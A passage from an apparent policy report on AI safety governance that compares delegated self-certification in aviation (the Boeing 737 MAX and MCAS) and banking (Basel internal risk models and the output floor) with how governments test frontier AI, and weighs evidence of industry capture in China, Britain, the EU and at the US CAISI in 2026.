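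The framework is not legally binding. But unlike the Alliance's commitments, it came from a state-backed laboratory and an outside partner, and they applied it to other organisations' models. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, so the laboratory can examine many leading models without asking permission.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the changes in 2026 concerned products already in use. By July, the internet regulator had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, according to a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree. Rules on AI services that imitate human interaction took effect the same month. Seven generative AI services that run on phones also completed their filings. The phone maker Oppo helped draft the 2025 standard, which has a section on such services.

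The government also said it would speed up work on a general AI law. Such a law could turn some voluntary practices into legal duties, as happened with the Alliance's earlier pledge.

The industry ministry was still mainly promoting AI. At the Alliance's plenary meeting in February, ministry official Gan Xiaobin described manufacturing as the main battlefield for AI, according to GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026). A month earlier, a CAICT report on AI safety governance had warned that safety testing was getting harder and that traditional management methods did not suit AI well. It proposed a framework of safety practices for companies.

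### Whether "capture" fits

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent by the industry. This is hard to show in China because the government often wants the same thing as the companies. For example, the final version of the 2023 regulation on generative AI was less restrictive than the draft and gave development as much weight as security. Companies benefited, but Singer and colleagues link the change to the Communist Party's wish to revive growth after the Covid lockdowns. The government might have relaxed the rules even if no company had asked.

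The generative AI standard offers some evidence against industry capture. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research group that translated it, found that the final version was much more detailed than the draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. If the 23 companies tried to weaken those parts, they failed. They may also have expected weak enforcement, since the translators doubted that officials could enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

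Companies have access to China's leaders. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft annual work report, and Liang later met President Xi Jinping. Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict that officials give extra weight to a founder of his status. But the leaders choose whom to invite and can stop listening at any time.

A Chinese company therefore has much less freedom than a British one to refuse a government request. Information capture is still possible, but its likelihood depends on the subject. Officials know better than any company what the Party considers subversive, so a company would struggle to mislead them about political content. Developers know more than officials about dangerous capabilities, and Chinese officials, like testers elsewhere, can't ask for results they don't know exist. The government's power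 to punish may make this worse, because a company that fears losing its right to operate has more reason to hide a bad result.

The shared interest in growth adds to the problem, because a ministry that wants factories to adopt AI quickly has less reason to question a developer's assurance that its model is safe. Independent tests, such as those by Shanghai AI Laboratory, could check these assurances for models with published weights. The laboratory could not test models that a company keeps to itself unless officials used their power to demand access.

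## Delegated certification in aviation and banking

Chinese developers write and mark some of their own safety tests. Aviation and banking regulators have long allowed a similar arrangement, known as delegated certification, in which companies carry out official checks on their own products. Even with legal powers, settled standards and decades of data on failures, these regulators missed dangers that people inside the companies knew about. Most government AI safety bodies have much less of all three.

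### How Boeing's employees act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new aircraft before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of this checking to people in industry, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Authorities in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best.

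The main American scheme is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005 and fully implemented four years later. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains how it works:

1. The FAA authorises a company to act on its behalf.
2. The company chooses employees to do the official checks. During the 737 MAX project their title was "authorized representative".
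3. The FAA decides which certification tasks to delegate and which to keep.
4. The representatives check that the design meets the rules. The FAA reviews their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the certificate.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and keep anything new or critical to safety for itself, but in practice manufacturers do most of the certification work. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

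Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appointed and managed its own representatives, and Boeing managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists. This arrangement spared the FAA many routine enquiries, but a panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the MAX found that it also prevented representatives from freely sharing their concerns with the agency. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, a check he thought no longer existed under ODA.

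### MCAS on its way through certification

The 737 MAX is an updated version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but MCAS relied on only one.

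On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months on their investigation and collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. They found that some Boeing employees had noticed the main weaknesses years earlier:

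| Date | Inside Boeing | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan, apparently without telling the FAA |
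| December 2015 | A representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| March 2016 | Two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Hours later the FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign |
| 2016 | A representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | The representative did not pass the concern to the FAA |

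The 2012 test was important because federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a fault within four seconds. But Boeing was not legally required to share the results, and the committee accepted that the representatives did not always break FAA rules by staying silent.

The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it delegated the final approval to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing also failed to submit certification documents on changes that made MCAS much more powerful.

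The FAA's own engineers missed the danger partly because they relied on Boeing to identify the new model's significant features. Boeing did not list MCAS, so the engineers did not focus on it. Gates (2021) adds in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that Boeing's safety assessment left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

The FAA's test pilots flew the MAX in the summer of 2016 and knew that the redesigned MCAS worked at lower speeds. Boeing also mentioned the change in briefings, though it played down the significance. But the FAA's offices communicated poorly with one another, and key staff never understood when MCAS would activate or what would happen if it activated repeatedly.

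FAA engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash. They began questioning Boeing closely in January 2019 and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing that conclusion when the second plane crashed.

### A few dozen officials and 1,500 delegates

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 47 staff, depending on the count. Only 23 to 25 of them were engineers or technical project managers, and by one count only six of the engineers were senior. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, or at least 60 for each of those technical staff. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work.

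Delegation is partly meant to save officials' time, so a high ratio is not a fault in itself. But a small office has to know what to check, and the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it. A 2015 audit had already found that officials often identified minor issues such as paperwork errors.

The representatives had divided loyalties, since Boeing paid and supervised them. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Officials also felt outmatched. In a 2019–20 FAA survey, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing toy weapons to a knife fight. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure hindered safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organisation responded, and unhappy employees may have been more willing to respond.

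The House investigators called the result regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing, for example over rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. MCAS fits the theory of information capture better, because Boeing didn't need to win over officials who didn't know there was anything to dispute.

Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed on the central facts. It concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood MCAS, and that the ODA structure did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

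Delegation was therefore only part of the problem. A government engineer with the same incomplete documents could easily have approved MCAS too. Boeing's representatives had the expertise to spot its weaknesses, and some of them did, but the system offered little incentive to tell the FAA and discouraged them from doing so in several ways.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's delegation since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems to the FAA. The FAA approves each new representative, and companies may not stop representatives from talking to the agency. Before the FAA delegates a decision on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The law also allows larger fines for companies that put undue pressure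 on representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

Earlier penalties had been tiny for a company of Boeing's size. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle two enforcement cases and 11 other investigations, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The initial payment was about 0.015% of Boeing's gross profit of more than $80 billion over roughly the same period as the violations.

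HSToday reports that the FAA itself decided whether the MAX's design changes complied with the rules when it recertified the plane in November 2020. But investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots respond to an MCAS failure. A regulator that takes back a task may still depend on the company for the equipment, setting or people a test needs.

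The law also required an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel held more than 250 interviews, and the FAA published its report, which lists 27 findings. Boeing staff, including some who acted for the FAA, doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (October 2024), the DOT Office of Inspector General also judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories ineffective.

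Boeing kept its ODA status throughout. In May 2022, the FAA renewed it for three years instead of the standard five to press for improvements, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). In May 2025, the agency renewed it for another three years after what it called improvements "in most areas", Air Freight News reports.

The FAA took back one delegated job, the issuing of airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual finished plane is safe to operate and are separate from design approval. Boeing lost the right to issue them for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume for some planes, with the two issuing certificates on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the agency found comparable production quality whichever of them issued the certificates (FAA, 2026). Boeing resumed issuing them for all MAX and 787 planes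 on 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks with Boeing let the FAA compare delegated checks directly with its own, which it could not do in the MCAS case. The comparison was fairly weak because Boeing knew which weeks the FAA was checking. Similar results could also mean that the factory was building good planes, since even a careless inspector would then find few faults. The comparison also covered production, while MCAS was a failure of design approval. Two of the Inspector General's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to existing models, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737.

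### Banks that measure their own risk

Banks can benefit more directly from their own assessments, because the results determine how strict a rule they face. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on minimum standards, which each country writes into its own law.

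The first Basel accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a fixed weight. A loan of 100 to a company counted as 100, so the bank needed capital of 8 whether the company was solid or close to failure. This gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who paid more interest, because lending to them required no more capital.

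Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to fix this by letting banks use their own risk models if a supervisor approved them. In the most advanced version, a bank estimates for each loan the probability that the borrower will default within a year, the amount that would be outstanding at that point, and the share of that amount the bank would lose. A formula in the accord turns these estimates into a capital requirement, which is intended to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

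The default probability matters a great deal. For a loan of 100 to a large company, with 45% of the money lost on default and an effective maturity of two and a half years, the Basel II formula gives these results:

| Bank's estimate of yearly default risk | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114.9 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 92.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5% | 69.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 29.7 | 2.4 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of borrowers' annual default risk from 1% to 0.5% reduces the capital it must hold against those loans by about a quarter, and its supervisor may struggle to show that the lower figure is wrong. If 100 borrowers each have a 1% chance of default and fail independently, there is a 37% chance that none will default in a given year. With 10,000 borrowers, the error would be much easier to see. However, defaults cluster in recessions, so a run of good years can make a bad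 model look accurate.

Approval could free up a lot of capital. *The run on the Rock* (2008), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, recounts that Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, got permission to use its own models in June 2007 and announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend the next month. In September, worried customers queued to withdraw their savings. The bank had planned to pay out capital shortly before it needed all its reserves. It had run short of funding, so its failure does not prove that its models understated loan losses.

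### Did the banks understate risk?

The clearest evidence comes from Germany, where banks switched to their own models one loan portfolio at a time. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig used this gradual switch to compare loans made under the model-based and standard approaches. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the model-based approach had lower risk weights, yet they defaulted more often and lost more money.

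The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and understated it to the supervisor. Honest modelling errors would not easily explain that pattern.

Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), studied American loans that several banks had made jointly. Each bank estimated the default risk of the same borrower, so the estimates should have been similar. Across whole portfolios, they differed by up to one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 9% to 12%. Banks with less capital, which most needed low estimates, tended to report lower risks, though the comparison doesn't show which bank was right about a borrower.

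*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2014) examined 115 banks in 21 OECD countries and found that their risk-weighted assets fell relative to total assets once supervisors had approved their models. The fall was larger among weakly capitalised banks, in countries with weak legal frameworks for supervision, and where supervisors oversaw many banks with approved models, a pattern that better measurement alone would not produce. Some of the fall could still be legitimate, because Basel II was meant to reward safe lending.

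### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a limit called the output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but it must also calculate its risk-weighted assets by the standard method, and its total cannot fall below 72.5% of the standard result. If the bank's model gives 40 where the standard method gives 100, the floor raises the figure to 72.5:

| Calculation | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
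|---|---|---|
| Bank's own model, no floor | 40 | 3.2 |
| Floor at 50% | 50 | 4.0 |
| Floor at 55% | 55 | 4.4 |
| Full floor, 72.5% | 72.5 | 5.8 |
| Standard method alone | 100 | 8.0 |

The full floor makes this bank hold about 80% more capital than its model would require. The supervisor doesn't have to prove that the model is wrong, and the bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate below 72.5. The bank still saves 2.2 compared with the standard method, so it has some reason both to measure risk well and to understate it.

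A floor is also crude. If the assets are as safe as the model predicts, the bank holds 2.6 more than it needs, and it could swap them for riskier assets without holding more capital until the floor stops binding. The floor also applies to the bank's total, so a cautious estimate for one portfolio can offset an optimistic estimate for another. If the bank adds a second portfolio for which the model gives 110 and the standard method 100, its models give 150 in total, just above the floor of 145, and it keeps the whole reduction on the first portfolio.

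Countries have adopted the floor unevenly. Australia has applied it in full since 2023. The EU started at 50% in January 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, with relief for some company loans and mortgages until the end of 2032. Britain delayed it until January 2027, and Canada paused at 67.5%. In 2023, American regulators proposed ending the use of banks' own models for credit risk altogether, but began redrafting the plan after banks objected strongly. Large American banks must already meet a separate minimum based on a standard calculation.

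### How well the comparison fits AI

No government has authorised an AI developer's staff to certify models on its behalf. EU supervision, which starts from the providers' own assessments, comes closest. Aviation and banking regulators had several advantages over today's AI bodies:

| | Aviation | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The FAA must certify a design before sale | Supervisors approve models and can demand more capital | The EU AI Office can restrict a model, while UK AISI and CAISI cannot |
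| Standards | Detailed design rules | A standard method to compare with the bank's model | No agreed measure of acceptable risk |
| Loss records | Decades of flights and accident investigations | Decades of defaults | A few years of incidents, many known only from developers |
| Pace of change | Designs stay in service for decades | Loan types change slowly | Leading models can be months apart |

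Commercial flight became extremely safe while manufacturers' employees did much of the official checking. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, with more than 10 million flights a year. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% over 20 years. People investigate failures much more closely than successes like this one, which weakens the otherwise reasonable conclusion that delegation to AI companies will go worse.

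That record shows that extensive delegation and very high safety can coexist. It is weaker evidence for ODA specifically, because the scheme was fully in place only from 2009 and aircraft stay in service for decades, so many of the planes in those figures had designs that the FAA certified under the older system. Both MAX crashes also happened to foreign airlines, so they don't appear in the American record. Pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to that record.

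Aviation has another advantage that AI may lack. A crash is impossible to hide, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer loses sales. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. If someone designs a weapon with a chatbot's help, investigators may never connect the attack to the model. Banking looks more like AI in this respect, because a bank can understate its risks for years before anyone notices, and others may bear much of the loss.

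### Which lessons carry over

The MCAS failure began when Boeing decided that the feature was not significant. AI developers make similar judgements, such as whether a model qualifies for an exemption from outside evaluation under the EU's code of practice. A regulator could set its own triggers for closer scrutiny, such as a large jump in a test score or new access to tools, so that scrutiny does not depend solely on the developer's description of the model.

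The experience of Boeing's representatives is also a good reason for regulators to talk directly with a developer's technical staff. Researchers inside AI companies will probably notice many problems first, and the company's formal reports may leave them out. The EU's whistleblower tool helps, but it is meant for alleging violations. In several cases, people at Boeing broke no rule by staying silent, so regulators also need to hear about doubts that fall short of an accusation.

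Plosser and Santos's method would be fairly easy to copy. Several evaluators could run the same test on the same version of a model, and officials could look for developers whose own results are consistently milder than everyone else's. The evaluators would need access to the model and would have to agree on how to run the test, but they would not need a long record of disasters.

An output floor is harder to copy, because AI has no standard method that produces the 100 in the example. The nearest equivalent would be to require a fixed set of safeguards for every model above some level of capability or computing power, regardless of the developer's own assessment. Some harmless models would have safeguards they don't need, just as some safe banks hold more capital than they need under the floor. But developers would gain less from a flattering assessment, even if the regulator couldn't measure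 a model's risk exactly.

People who apply lessons from these industries to AI have often treated aviation as a success to imitate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that new AI models, like cars and aeroplanes, could be lethal if badly designed and should have to pass safety tests before release. He wanted outsiders and government experts to run some of those tests, which would rely less on company staff than the FAA did for the MAX. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) found little evidence that competition had pushed the aviation industry to adopt AI recklessly. Frontier AI developers compete under much lighter regulation, so they may not show the same restraint.

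*Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2023) draws on corporate governance more widely and argues that developers should have internal auditors who are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. That would avoid one weakness of the arrangement at Boeing, where the representatives dealt with the FAA through managers. But the auditors would still be company employees, and formal independence may not protect them from pressure, since the FAA also describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group within the company.

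## Evidence on whether company input informed or captured governments

The evidence on AI companies' dealings with governments consists mainly of interviews, published test results and anonymous leaks. Nothing public is comparable to the internal Boeing records that House investigators had when they accused the FAA of regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is still useful for sorting the available evidence. It requires a defined public interest, a shift away from that interest, and deliberate industry action behind the shift.

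### What 17 interviews can show

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. The lead author held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American civil society groups and four with European or British ones. The team did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

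The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy:

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, in private or at dinners and panels |
| Academia | 10 | Companies fund university research or supply its computing power |
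| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold information, or release only what helps them |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and admired executives |
| Media | 7 | Companies influence coverage that policymakers see |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies offer campaign money, or favours too small for ethics rules to cover |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Companies delay the work of standards bodies |
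| Information overload | 1 | Companies send officials more than they can assess |

Agenda-setting includes voluntary pledges and the claim that regulation would make America lose an "arms race" with China. One expert thought that announcements such as the 2023 White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. This fits what happened at Seoul, where governments spread a practice that leading developers had devised. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where they have far more data than officials do.

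Information overload, which is central to Wagner's theory, came up only once, while information management came up in nine interviews. This supports the view that selective disclosure is the bigger problem in AI. The results on cultural capture are mixed. Status came up in seven interviews, but nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in banking. However, the interviews took place before the American institute reached its first testing agreements, so they provide little evidence about officials who work alongside company engineers.

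Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak regulation or none, which *Preventing Regulatory Capture* would call corrosive capture. Only three interviews discussed companies using rules against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) agrees that technology firms have rarely lobbied for barriers against rivals, and warns that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, could also sway a central AI regulator. This warning is fair for a regulator with wide powers, but those groups have no obvious stake in how UK AISI tests a model's hacking skills.

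Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed, arguing in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that the companies' control of narrative and regulation threatens the rule of law.

The table shows in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, but not how often companies used it or whether it changed a policy. The list may also have prompted some answers. The researchers used a small sample, chosen partly for convenience, so the gap between nine interviews and seven means very little. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came close, so even the first part of the capture test is hard to settle. The study is best used as a guide to where investigators should look.

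### Safety research as an argument against regulation

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies set the agenda by using safety research to steer governments towards voluntary standards, and that tests of models are especially useful for this. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes their own safety frameworks look sufficient. But companies also describe the science of testing as too young to support detailed laws. In his 2024 response to SB 1047, a Californian AI bill, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave that reason for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early".

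Government institutes can strengthen both claims because their involvement makes company testing look more scientific. Yew and Judge worry that an institute may persuade the public to trust a private safety system instead of making AI safe.

The two claims are compatible, though, because a company can revise a voluntary policy quickly, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad law. Immature tests are therefore a safer basis for a voluntary policy than for a law. UK AISI's own chief scientist thinks that testing cannot yet rule out all risks. An argument can be correct and still serve a company's interests, and Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques are ineffective. Their discussion of testing doesn't trace any dropped or weakened law to the argument.

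Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach finds that they used stories about AI's past and future to support particular kinds of regulation and to cast others as anything from unworkable to anti-American. But not all industry witnesses wanted weak rules. Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests at one of the hearings, though Congress has not enacted them.

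### Six cases against the capture test

| Case | Clear public interest | Shift towards industry | Industry caused it deliberately | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers fix flaws that government testers find | Yes | No | – | A case in which testers wanted to delay a release |
| The EU AI Act exempts some open-source systems | Disputed | Yes | Possibly | Records of whose arguments changed the text |
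| Testing in Britain stays voluntary | Yes | No earlier duty to weaken | Not shown | What companies told ministers in private |
| Companies control testers' access | Yes | No earlier right to lose | In part | The full testing agreements |
| Companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Disputed | Depends on the baseline | In part | Drafts, and the changes companies requested |
| CAISI stops publishing assessments | Yes | Probably | Reports point to the White House | The instruction and the reasons for it |

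The best evidence that company cooperation informed governments is that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses that UK AISI and CAISI could not have found so easily without the companies' help. UK AISI has also published results that embarrassed both firms, which a captured tester would be unlikely to do. However, developers usually want to close holes in their safeguards anyway, so the gap between company and government interests (b in Crawford and Sobel's model) is small here. A dispute over a profitable release would be a harder test of UK AISI's independence, but no such dispute appears to be public. Yew and Judge note that the institute also often withholds its results and does not reveal whether companies acted on them. Outsiders therefore can't tell from its published criticism how often it kept quiet.

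The open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act comes closest to a visible lobbying effect on an AI law. In 2021 Google asked the EU to clarify that the Act did not cover open-source software. The final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to certain transparency duties, so Google got part of what it wanted. This does not prove that Google caused the change, because the exemption also benefits universities and volunteer programmers, and lawmakers may have had them in mind.

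Figures on lobbying measure how much companies lobbied, but not whether they changed policy. According to Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In the same year, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official and a co-founder of Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the AI Act. Mistral later signed the Act's code of practice and complained about the burden of the rules, so it evidently did not escape them entirely. Tran and colleagues report that research on other American regulations finds at best weak links between what commenters request and what the final rules contain.

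Carpenter and Moss's test looks for a shift in policy, so it could miss capture in Britain, where testing is voluntary. The Commons committee gave a specific account of the public interest when it listed the lack of statutory access among the country's weaknesses. But Britain never had a legal duty of access for companies to weaken. If a developer privately persuaded a minister not to propose one, there would be no shift to observe.

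Company control of access raises the same difficulty. UK AISI had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the standard in the EU code, which gives a rough measure of what testers need. Governments left companies free to set the terms. This is dependence, and it would become capture if a company tried to stop a law by threatening to withdraw access. British officials decided early on to keep developers friendly, which suggests that a company might not need to make the threat.

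In the White House accord of September 2026, leading developers agreed to admit outside evaluators and accept other obligations. Whether this suggests capture depends heavily on the baseline. The Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) praises the accord as "shaped with industry input" and prefers it to years of rulemaking. The companies previously owed the federal government very little, so the accord adds something. It looks much weaker when compared with public opinion. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. A statute would be a much better measure of the public interest than opinion polls, but there is no federal AI safety statute.

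### The White House and CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost much of its independence in 2026, but the reported pressure came mostly from the White House. Around April, according to the report relayed by CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. The White House also removed Collin Burns in April.

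In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished an executive order. Hindustan Times reported in June that the order was a victory for Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wanted model testing to put more weight on security. Cairncross and others then told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out the order. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo released around the same time left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

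Chris Fall resigned as director in July. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, according to Financial Express, so his resignation is weak evidence for any theory. The name change to "Super Intelligence" is better evidence of political direction. By 30 September, soon after Trump's order, NIST had put the new term at the top of its main page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). The speed shows that a technical agency will follow a political instruction about words, but not that anyone altered a test result.

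In October a White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason for a plan to move three senior CAISI staff. On 8 November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. No further change to this arrangement appears to have become public by early December.

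The halt on publications meets the first two parts of the capture test fairly well. Public assessments let researchers and customers learn about a model from someone other than its developer, and stopping them spares developers bad publicity. The third part is missing. Cairncross and Bessent reportedly wanted to give security officials more control, which developers had reason to dislike because it could slow releases. OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power.

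Some evidence points the other way. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could delay new models. He may have absorbed the industry's outlook long before he entered government, as the theory of cultural capture would predict. But his reported warning was about slow testing and included no request that CAISI stop publishing. Kratsios, one of the two officials invited to run the centre, also told Congress in July that it needed more resources. The White House may want CAISI to do its job well even if it also wants to control it.

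Political direction therefore explains the events of 2026 better than capture does. But the two could combine, because once a few White House officials control what CAISI publishes, a company has fewer people to persuade and technical staff have less chance to object in public.

The November 2026 elections may help to distinguish political opposition from capture. According to Wiblin, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and many Republicans also favour action on AI. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If Congress passes binding rules and Trump vetoes them, political opposition would be the obvious reason for their failure. If popular proposals lose their main requirements in committee after companies object, the evidence for capture would be much stronger.

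### Why OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI

In a policy blueprint published around the time of the June order, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

OpenAI may have wanted competent oversight. A better-funded CAISI would find more faults in OpenAI's models, and as a civilian agency it had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers, whereas security agencies would probably keep theirs secret. If so, the company's interest largely coincided with the public's.

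The less generous reading is that OpenAI preferred to deal with a friendly agency. CAISI cannot block a release, and part of its job is to defend the industry abroad. The alternative in June was a larger role for security officials, who might judge a model too risky and delay it. Lehane's remark about relationships fits this reading well, although any tester needs a working relationship with developers.

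The timing makes it likely that self-interest played some part, but both readings could be true. OpenAI's position on giving CAISI legal power to delay a release, or to publish a critical report without the developer's consent, would be better evidence of its motives. The lobbying had not restored CAISI's public reports by November, and a failed attempt to influence policy does not meet the second part of the capture test, whatever the motive.

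By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* had proposed shared safety standards to governments and rival developers, which would apply as models cross successive capability thresholds. It suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct next word a one-in-four chance would score 4. A developer that crossed a threshold would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further.

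This is the kind of agenda-setting that Wei's interviewees described, but it could still be good advice. The standards would bind OpenAI as well as its competitors and spread the burden of caution, which OpenAI says it bore when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. But perplexity scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and count words in the same way, and for an unreleased model the developer would have to run the test or give someone else access. A critic who calls the adoption of this measure capture would need to show that a government chose it over one that served the public better, and that OpenAI's lobbying was an important reason.

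## Building expertise and legal access inside government

OpenAI was not alone in wanting a stronger CAISI. By the end of 2026, members of Congress had put forward at least half a dozen bills that would give the government more expertise or more power over frontier developers. More money would help most with two parts of the expertise gap, skilled people and computing power. Private information is mainly a legal problem:

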